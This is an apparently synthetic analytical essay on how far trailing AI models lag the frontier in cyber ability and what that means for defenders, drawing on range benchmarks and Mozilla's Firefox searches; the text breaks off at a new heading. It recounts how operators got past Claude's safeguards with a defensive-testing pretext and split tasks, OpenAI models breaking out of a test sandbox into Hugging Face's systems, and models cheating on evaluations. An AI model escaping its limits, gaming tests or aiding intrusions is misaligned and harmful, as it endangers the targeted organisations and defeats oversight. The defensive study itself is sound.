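# Defending against frontier-AI cyberattacks with an AI model one to two years behind

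## What cyber defenders do and what a lagging AI model means

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, noticing those who get in and repairing what they damage. Security products have long used narrow machine-learning tools for parts of this work. General-purpose AI models can now do much more of it, including finding and fixing flaws in program code and investigating alarms. Attackers can use the same abilities to break in. The strongest of these models at any given time, released or not, are called frontier models, and a few companies in the United States and China make them. Other countries buy access, download published models or build weaker ones of their own.

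In December 2026, a national cyber agency that protects ministries, hospitals and a power grid might have a model on its servers that is about as good as the best models of late 2024 or 2025. This is a trailing model, meaning its ability matches that of a frontier model from some months or years earlier. An attacker with a frontier model of late 2026 might want the patient records of one of the hospitals. The gap between two such models can be large. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which the best public models went, within eighteen months, from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. How much this gap hurts the agency depends on which parts of its work need a strong model.

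### One attack, from flaw to theft

An attack on software starts from a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it should not. A vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it, is called a zero-day. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working attack based on it, which can be much harder to develop than the vulnerability is to find. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a frontier model from the American company Anthropic found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but they doubt that anyone could easily turn the flaw into an exploit.

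The remaining stages are easiest to follow in a real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The operators chose the targets. Claude then scanned their systems and listed the services it could reach. In one sequence it found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for them, often to machines the outsider can't reach directly. Claude wrote an exploit, confirmed it worked, and used it to gain a foothold after a human approved. All this took the model one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes.

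Intruders rarely break in at the machine that holds the data they want, so they move from one internal system to another, which is called lateral movement. Claude did this by collecting credentials, such as certificates left in configuration files, and trying them on each system. In the last stage it logged in to a database, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also reported credentials that turned out not to work, so the operators had to check its results.

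Testers have built much the same chain into a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack or defence. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its objective as stealing data from a protected internal database.

The model used in the espionage campaign dates from 2025, so it was no better than the one the agency in this scenario may now own. Attackers could already do a good deal with such a model, mostly using ordinary open-source hacking tools. A 2026 frontier model mainly adds capability in the first two stages. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. A hospital that has installed every available fix is still vulnerable to such an attack.

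### The defender's tasks

Each stage gives the defender something to do, and some of the tasks begin long before any attacker appears.

| Task | What the work consists of | Stage it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code | Look for vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them | Flaw |
| Sort the reports | Separate real flaws from false positives (reports of a flaw where there is none) and rank them by danger | Flaw |
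| Write the patch | Change the software so that the flaw goes and everything else still works | Exploit |
| Install the patch | Put the change on every machine that runs the software | Entry |
| Watch for intruders | Read logs and alarms for scanning, odd logins and unusual copying | Entry, movement, theft |
| Limit the damage | Cut off machines, cancel stolen credentials, keep networks apart | Movement, theft |
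| Recover | Restore systems and close the way in | A second attack |

Language models have changed most in searching for flaws and sorting reports of them. Carlini and colleagues use a simple method built on a scaffold, software that chooses what the model looks at, gives it tools and checks its answers. The scaffold puts a program and its source code in an isolated container. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. Copies of the model then work down the list, reading a file, guessing at a weakness and running the program to test the guess. A final copy receives each report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention. For one common class of flaw, errors in how a program handles memory, false positives are rare because a conventional tool can confirm the crash.

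The work slows down after vulnerabilities are found. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people were checking the reports before passing them on. Installing patches can take even longer. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems and identifies no work on using AI for this step.

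The delay is dangerous because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote exploits without human help, given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One of these exploits, which gave full control of a Linux machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The agency also does not own most of the code it depends on. It can search its own programs and open-source ones for flaws, but the makers of commercial software write the patches for their products, and the hospital has to install them. New Zealand NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders, treats finding flaws as one part of a longer process and tells organisations to assume that someone will break in. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand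 agencies signed, gives mostly similar advice: take systems off the internet where possible, patch faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in to what, and rehearse for a breach. Much of this is hardening, which makes break-ins more difficult or less harmful whatever the flaw, and none of the five measures requires a frontier model.

### Lag in ability, in access and in use

Lag, in the strict sense, is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and the trailing model reaching it. If a frontier model first completed a test in April 2026 and the agency's model first completes it in April 2027, the lag at that level is twelve months.

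A model's lag can differ from task to task. Claude Opus 4.6, the public model that Anthropic offered before Mythos Preview, found serious flaws almost everywhere Carlini and colleagues pointed it, but its success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero. A defender with Opus 4.6 was therefore far behind at writing exploits but much less so at finding flaws. This difference favours defenders, who mainly have to find and fix flaws. Being weak at exploits still hurts them, though, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw should be fixed first.

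A defender can also lag because it is denied access to a model that already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American organisations through Project Glasswing, while its terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the two groups. Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Anthropic chose the firms, so this was not a clean experiment, and the release of a patch does not show that any customer installed it. Still, the difference was large even though the excluded firms had AI models of their own. Defenders can also lose access they already have. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its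 two most advanced models for every customer, including allies.

Organisations also need time to put a model to work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe frontier tools as unreliable, hard to validate and hard to build safely into running systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", firms that spend very little on security and cannot change their defences in time, whatever the market offers. The UK NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) forecasts a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that do not.

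These delays add up. If the agency obtains a model that is twelve months behind and needs another six months to connect it to its logs and train its staff, the model will be eighteen months behind when that work is done. Attackers also need time to learn their tools, but defenders have to test more before relying on a model, because a bad patch can stop a hospital's machines, while a failed exploit usually does the attacker little harm. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to start with the weaker models they can get, because the procedures they build will carry over to stronger ones. That seems right for the agency, since a modest model that already reads its logs is more useful than a better one still in procurement.

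### Who could attack with a frontier model

A state with its own AI laboratory is the most obvious candidate. It could use a model before release and without the safety filters that providers of hosted models use to block requests they judge dangerous. In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations.

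Someone could also steal a model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without a provider's monitoring or filters.

Most people who misuse a hosted model talk their way past its safeguards. The 2025 espionage group told Claude that it was working for legitimate security firms on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Among them, CyberScoop lists Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations and an exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates. The main finding, according to the same article, is that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Providers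 can count only the misuse they notice, so the true number of such users is unknown.

The attacker may also be an AI agent that no one directed to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling these models rogue. In their view, the models pursued the task they had, and the people in charge had not enforced its limits. The dispute matters little for Hugging Face, which faced frontier models with reduced safeguards either way.

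Many attackers don't have frontier AI. The UK NCSC expected most to rely on commercial and open-source models, which the defending agency's older model may be able to match.

### Two opposed arguments, and what parity means

An old, pessimistic argument in computer security is that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender must find and close them all. By this reasoning, a weaker model will miss some flaws, and an attacker can use any one of them. Guo and colleagues judge that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

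An advantage for defenders is that they own the code, the logs and the network, and can act first. A software maker can search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy, and an agency can take a server offline whenever it chooses. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the British NCSC, has said that frontier models already help the government find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*).

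Neither argument settles much on its own. The pessimistic one covers only how an intruder gets in. An intruder who has found the single flaw must still collect credentials, move through the network and copy data, and could be detected at each step. Searching for flaws is uncertain for attackers too. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 running their scaffold a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who holds that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, which differs from one defender to the next.

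The best evidence for the optimistic argument comes from defenders who had the frontier model, Mythos Preview. Mosk found that, for firms that had it, the probability that attackers were already exploiting a vulnerability when it became public fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms. This doesn't show whether defenders with a weaker model would keep the advantage of acting first, which is what the agency needs to know.

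The natural point of comparison is parity. Attacker and defender are at parity on a task when the best models they each have access to would do it equally well with the same scaffold and computing budget. A defender at parity can still lose if it is slow to act. If a hospital takes 471 days to install a patch, the quality of the model that wrote the patch makes little difference. A defender far from parity may also come to no harm, because an attacker's model cannot log in through a page that an agency has taken off the internet.

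## How far trailing models lag in measured hacking ability

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. That comparison is relevant to the agency because an open-weight model is one of the few strong models it could keep on its own servers, though attackers can download the same model. The tests consist mainly of attacks, so the scores are direct evidence of what an intruder could do but only indirect evidence of how well a model can defend. Hugging Face did, however, use open-weight models to fend off the July intrusion.

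### The British comparison of July 2026

The fullest estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI chose two Chinese open-weight models that were candidates to lead in cyber ability when they were released: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It then looked for the closed model that each one matched and counted the months between their release dates.

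They used 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, exploiting a flaw in a website or getting past a cryptographic check. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

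A budget of 2.5 million tokens is small, and some models might have outperformed their matches with more, so AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The institute also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack starts from inside the network, and its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

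The institute derives a lag of four to seven months from GLM-5.2's two results. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives the range result less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped where it did because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it failed to carry out a long plan. The difference matters to a defender because a good scaffold or a human supervisor can keep a plan on track but can't easily supply a missing skill.

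The simulated networks were also easy targets. They had no defenders or security software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack that a hospital's monitoring might catch within the hour scored as well as a quiet one. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than the measured one.

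The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reached nearly the same answer with different tests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its general ability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

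The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculates that one full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. At these prices, an agency could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. The extra runs are useful where a tool can easily check each result, as with a crash that confirms a memory error, but of little use if they all get stuck at the same step. An agency that hosts a model itself would have different costs, because it pays for hardware and electricity instead.

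### Kimi K3 and full control of the target

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model seven weeks older, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that none of the 35 measured cyber ability.

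UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) filled that gap a week later. It relies partly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones. Early ones include crashing the program, and later ones include reading and writing its memory at will. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like, which amounts to full control of the target.

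K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was much wider at the top milestone, full control, which K3 reached in none of the 41 cases and the leading American models reached in 20 on average. This milestone matters most to an attacker, because crashing a browser does not give access to the network behind it.

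On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. A success rate of one in ten can be enough for an attacker if failed runs cost little and go unnoticed, but it is far from certain that they would go unnoticed on a monitored network.

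UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison fits an attacker with an unfiltered frontier model, such as a state with its own laboratory. An ordinary customer would get less out of the same models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern on other tests. K3 sustained long attacks where GLM-5.2 had often got no further than scouting or an early exploit, but it produced no verified solution on the hardest set.

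K3's training may explain why it is so weak at exploits despite doing so well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the company of doing so. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so such answers would contain little about writing exploits. This explanation is conjecture, but any country that builds a model by imitating a filtered one should expect its cyber ability to lag behind its general scores.

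### GLM-5.3 and the moving frontier

The best open-weight models got much better at exploiting flaws within a month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and Baptista and Chen reported the company's figures for Reuters. By those figures, the open-weight model had caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but still trailed it at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent against 83.8 for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, and 54.4 percent against 78.0 on ExploitBench.

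GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is also close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. That would put the lag in writing exploits at about four months. The comparison is rough because different testers produced the two scores, and even the government institutes' score for GLM-5.2 moved from 21.4 to 24.4 percent between two reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI.

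Anthropic's researchers accept that GLM-5.3 has caught up with an important part of what Mythos Preview could do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model can build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in stressing these safeguard failures, but safeguards are a weak barrier on any model that an attacker can download and alter.

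The ability carries over to real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't need a frontier model to take advantage of slow patching.

Cheating by models makes all such scores less certain. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, and separate tests in which it succeeded at multistage attacks. AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, which include closed models. The measured lag could therefore overstate or understate the real one.

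Closed models improved as well. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, three months before K3's single success. The British institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched a week before Kimi K3, failed in every attempt. The institute was already testing GPT-6 Astra by late September, less than three months after Sol's launch. When models improve this quickly, even a short lag can leave a defender without an ability that the attacker has.

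### From months to task length

A model's time horizon is one way to estimate how much ability it lacks, which a lag in months does not show. The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes on tasks like those in the set, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

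In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models was doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats as an upper bound. By February 2026, AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

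If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a frontier model's horizon is 2^(L/d) times that of a model *L* months behind. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 12-month lag is 2.55 doublings, so the frontier model's horizon is about 5.9 times as long.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
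| 24 months | 8 | 19 | 34 |

Suppose the agency's model reliably completes tasks that take an expert one hour. At the fastest of these rates, a model a year ahead would complete tasks of about six hours, and a model two years ahead would complete tasks of 34 hours. The 34-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the British set takes 12 hours.

The attacker's 34-fold longer time horizon matters only for tasks that fall between the two models' horizons, so it doesn't make the attacker 34 times as dangerous. Both models can judge an alarm that would take an analyst ten minutes, and neither can manage alone a break-in that would take an expert three months. How many of the tasks in between an attack requires depends on the target. People can also split long tasks into shorter ones, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did with their attack, and a defender can do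 the same with a long investigation.

The table also shows why a fixed lag leaves a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls from eight months to 4.7, the gap for a model one year behind grows from a factor of about three to about six. To keep the gap at three, the agency would have to cut its lag to seven months.

For the same reason, open-weight models may have gained less on the frontier than suggested by the drop in their lag from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. With horizons doubling every eight months, the 2025 lag meant that frontier models' horizons were 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as those of open-weight models. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2026 lag means a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8, which is no improvement. But if horizons were already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the ratio then was 2.4 to 4.4, and open-weight models have closed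 part of the gap.

The frontier's current pace is uncertain. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the 4.7-month doubling trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had become too easy, with Mythos Preview solving all six of the longest ones every time. The trend before those models is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the token limit lowers scores, and recent models gain the most from a higher limit. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could therefore be further ahead than the table shows.

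The measured lags all give the time since the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. An agency under attack today would rather know how long it must wait for a model as good as the attacker's. scaling01 estimates both lags for general ability. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the second, the overall trend in Chinese models implied that one would equal Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score after only four months, so the forecast was too pessimistic for that skill. Both estimates count from release dates, so the lag behind a laboratory's unreleased model is longer by the time between the laboratory's first use of it and its release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement.

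### Models from other countries

An agency that installed GLM-5.3 on release would have been roughly half a year behind the closed frontier. To be a year or two behind, it would have to keep using that model after newer ones appeared, or rely on a weaker national model, which a government may choose for reasons other than ability.

The lag of national models is much less clear, because none of these comparisons gives a cyber lag for a model trained in France, South Korea, Japan or the United Arab Emirates. The British comparison covers two Chinese open-weight models, and the American assessments cover American and Chinese ones. scaling01 leaves Europe out, arguing that it has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing. An open-weight model from one of those four countries that clearly beat GLM-5.2 would have been an obvious candidate for the British test, so four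 to seven months is probably the smallest lag such a country should assume for its own model.

General scores are a poor substitute for a cyber test, because a model's lag in hacking can differ from its general lag. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability, whereas K3's exploits were much weaker than its general scores would suggest. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A typical national model may be well behind those leading open-weight models.

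The agency could test its model itself using ExploitBench or CTF-Archive, which are both public. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult puzzles in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. The agency could compare its result with the scores CAISI has published for CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of the puzzles, Opus 4.8 solved 48.4 percent, Mythos Preview 65.6 percent and GPT-5.5 70.5 percent. The comparison would be fair only if the agency used a similar scaffold and token budget, and someone would have to check the run records for cheating.

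Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that was trained on the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the American centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. A national developer's own scores warrant the same caution. The agency would also need some unpublished tasks, and drawing them from its own logs and code would test the model on defensive work.

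## Firefox in 2026: an older and a newer model search the same browser

Firefox provides more direct evidence than test scores do about how well an older model can defend real software. Two models of different ability searched the browser's code for flaws in early 2026, and its maker, Mozilla, published the results. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 in February, and Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

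Opus 4.6 is a reasonable stand-in for a good trailing model, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on narrow hacking tasks. An agency with a model from 2025 would have something weaker than either.

### How the two searches ran

Anthropic ran the first search and chose Firefox because the browser is complex and among the best-tested open-source programs. Its researchers began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. After twenty minutes Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may let an attacker put something harmful there. Three researchers confirmed the flaw and sent Mozilla a report with a patch the model had proposed. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

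Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk, without waiting for Anthropic to check each one. After two weeks Anthropic had scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, these covered 22 security flaws and 90 other bugs. Some of the minor bugs were of a kind Mozilla already catches by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Others were logic errors that fuzzing had missed. Every report came with a small test case, so Mozilla's engineers could reproduce the problem quickly, and they began fixing the first flaws within hours.

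Mozilla ran the second search itself. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers built a scaffold on top of their fuzzing system and tried it with Opus 4.6. They watched the first runs and adjusted the instructions, then spread the work over many temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. The core instruction told the model that there was a bug in a particular part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. Because the model could run its test cases, the scaffold could discard any suspected bug that couldn't be reproduced. The engineers also built steps to remove duplicates, rank the flaws and track each one until a fix reached users. When Mozilla got an early version of Mythos Preview, it only had to swap the model. TechRadar quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying the process produced "almost no false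 positives".

Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are close to the oldest models the agency might own, but they produced too many false positives to use at scale. In those trials the models could read the code but not run anything. According to Mozilla, scaffolds that can test each suspected bug have since changed this completely, though the models have also improved. The older models might do better in a modern scaffold, but Mozilla reports no such trial.

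### What the counts measure

Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate flaw also requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim, and a low one does little harm.

| Severity | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Moderate | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Low | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
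| Total | 22 | 271 |

The newer model found twelve times as many flaws, but the share at each severity level was almost the same for both models. These severity ratings do not measure how hard a flaw was to find. Several flaws in the later batch had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, and some depended on rare combinations of events in distant parts of it.

Mozilla rates a flaw high when a crash shows the typical signs of a dangerous memory error, even if no one has built an exploit, because it assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. This helps a defender with a trailing model. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 exploited the flaws it had found in Firefox in only two cases, after several hundred runs that cost about $4,000, and only in a test setup without some of the browser's protections. If Mozilla had required a working exploit before fixing a flaw, it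 would have left nearly all of the older model's finds unfixed.

Comparing only the credits in Mozilla's security notices would wrongly suggest that the older model did far better than the newer one. Each numbered entry in a notice, called a CVE, normally stands for one publicly catalogued vulnerability. Mozilla credits Anthropic's researchers with 22 of the 51 entries for Firefox 148 (Mozilla, 2026) but only three of the 43 for Firefox 150 (Mozilla, 2026), all for flaws they had reported before the Mythos search. The 271 flaws from that search are grouped into three collective entries, which together cover 316 internally found bugs.

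### What differed besides the model

Anthropic released the two models about two months apart. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated, it grows about 1.3-fold in two months. The number of flaws found grew twelvefold. Both figures could be right, because a small gain in skill may uncover many flaws that were just beyond the older model's ability. But the two searches also differed in ways unrelated to the models.

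Mythos Preview, the newer model, may have had far more computing time than Opus 4.6. The search with Opus 4.6 took two weeks, but Mozilla does not give the duration, number of files or cost of the search with Mythos Preview.

The scaffold had also improved. Anthropic's researchers were outsiders to the Firefox code, while Mozilla's engineers knew where to look and how to recognise a real flaw. Mozilla says AI bug reports improved over those months mainly because models became more capable and techniques for directing them got better, but it does not say how much each contributed. It reports that a better model improves every stage, from spotting a flaw to building the test case and explaining the danger.

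The two models also searched different versions of the code, and in this respect the newer model had the harder job. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws from the first search. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its own team had then found dozens more with the same method. Mythos Preview searched for the flaws that remained and any that the latest changes had introduced.

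Mozilla's monthly totals allow a rough correction. Mozilla made between 17 and 31 security fixes a month in 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison read off its chart. February and March together had about 94 more fixes than two average months of 2025. Mozilla's breakdown of the April total lists the 271, another 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 split roughly equally among Mythos Preview flaws fixed in other releases, flaws other models found in the same pipeline, and flaws found by older methods such as fuzzing. That makes about 308 for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models in April. If older models also accounted for all of the extra 94 fixes in February and March, their total rises to about 130, and the newer model's lead shrinks from twelvefold to less than two and a half times.

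That estimate is generous to the older models, since reports from outside researchers also rose and the older models searched before the easy flaws had been found. Still, the 37 flaws that other models found in April are more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in any month of 2025. A defender without the newest model could have made large gains in securing one of the best-tested programs.

A controlled test would run both models on the same version of Firefox with the same scaffold and budget, and check how many of the newer model's findings the older one also made. Mozilla reports no such test. Without one, neither the two months between the releases nor the twelvefold difference in results is a good measure of how far behind a defender with Opus 4.6 was.

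### Flaws left behind

The important number for a defender is how many flaws the attacker's model can still find. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker's model can find a share *a* of them, and the defender's model finds and removes a share *d*. The number left for the attacker depends on how much these two sets of flaws overlap.

If the attacker's model can find everything the defender's model finds and more, *N*(*a* − *d*) flaws remain. If the two sets of finds are independent, the attacker's model is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the defender's model has found it, and *N* · *a* · (1 − *d*) remain. The figures below use invented numbers, *N* = 400 and *a* = 0.7, for illustration and are not an estimate for Firefox.

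| Share the defender finds | Left if its finds lie within the attacker's | Left if finds are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 224 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 112 |
| 0.7 (same as the attacker) | 0 | 84 |

A defender with a weak model leaves at least 200 flaws whether its finds overlap fully with the attacker's or are independent of them. The overlap matters more as the defender's model improves. A defender that finds 60 percent leaves 40 flaws with full overlap and 112 if the finds are independent. Even a defender with a model as good as the attacker's leaves 84 if the finds are independent. A defender can also raise *d* without a new model by running the old one more often, covering more files or improving its scaffold, as Mozilla did before it had Mythos Preview.

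If the number of flaws is cut from 200 to 40, an attacker who tries files at random would need roughly five times as many attempts to find a first flaw, and more if the 40 are also the hardest to find. That does not make a break-in five times less likely, because one flaw may be enough for an attacker.

Firefox also makes attacks harder by running each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that can do little to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. If the defender removes half the flaws of each kind, only a quarter of the possible pairs remain. Mozilla also saw both models repeatedly try one known route out of the sandbox and fail, because its engineers had already closed off the whole route by changing the browser's design, without needing either model.

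### When both sides search more

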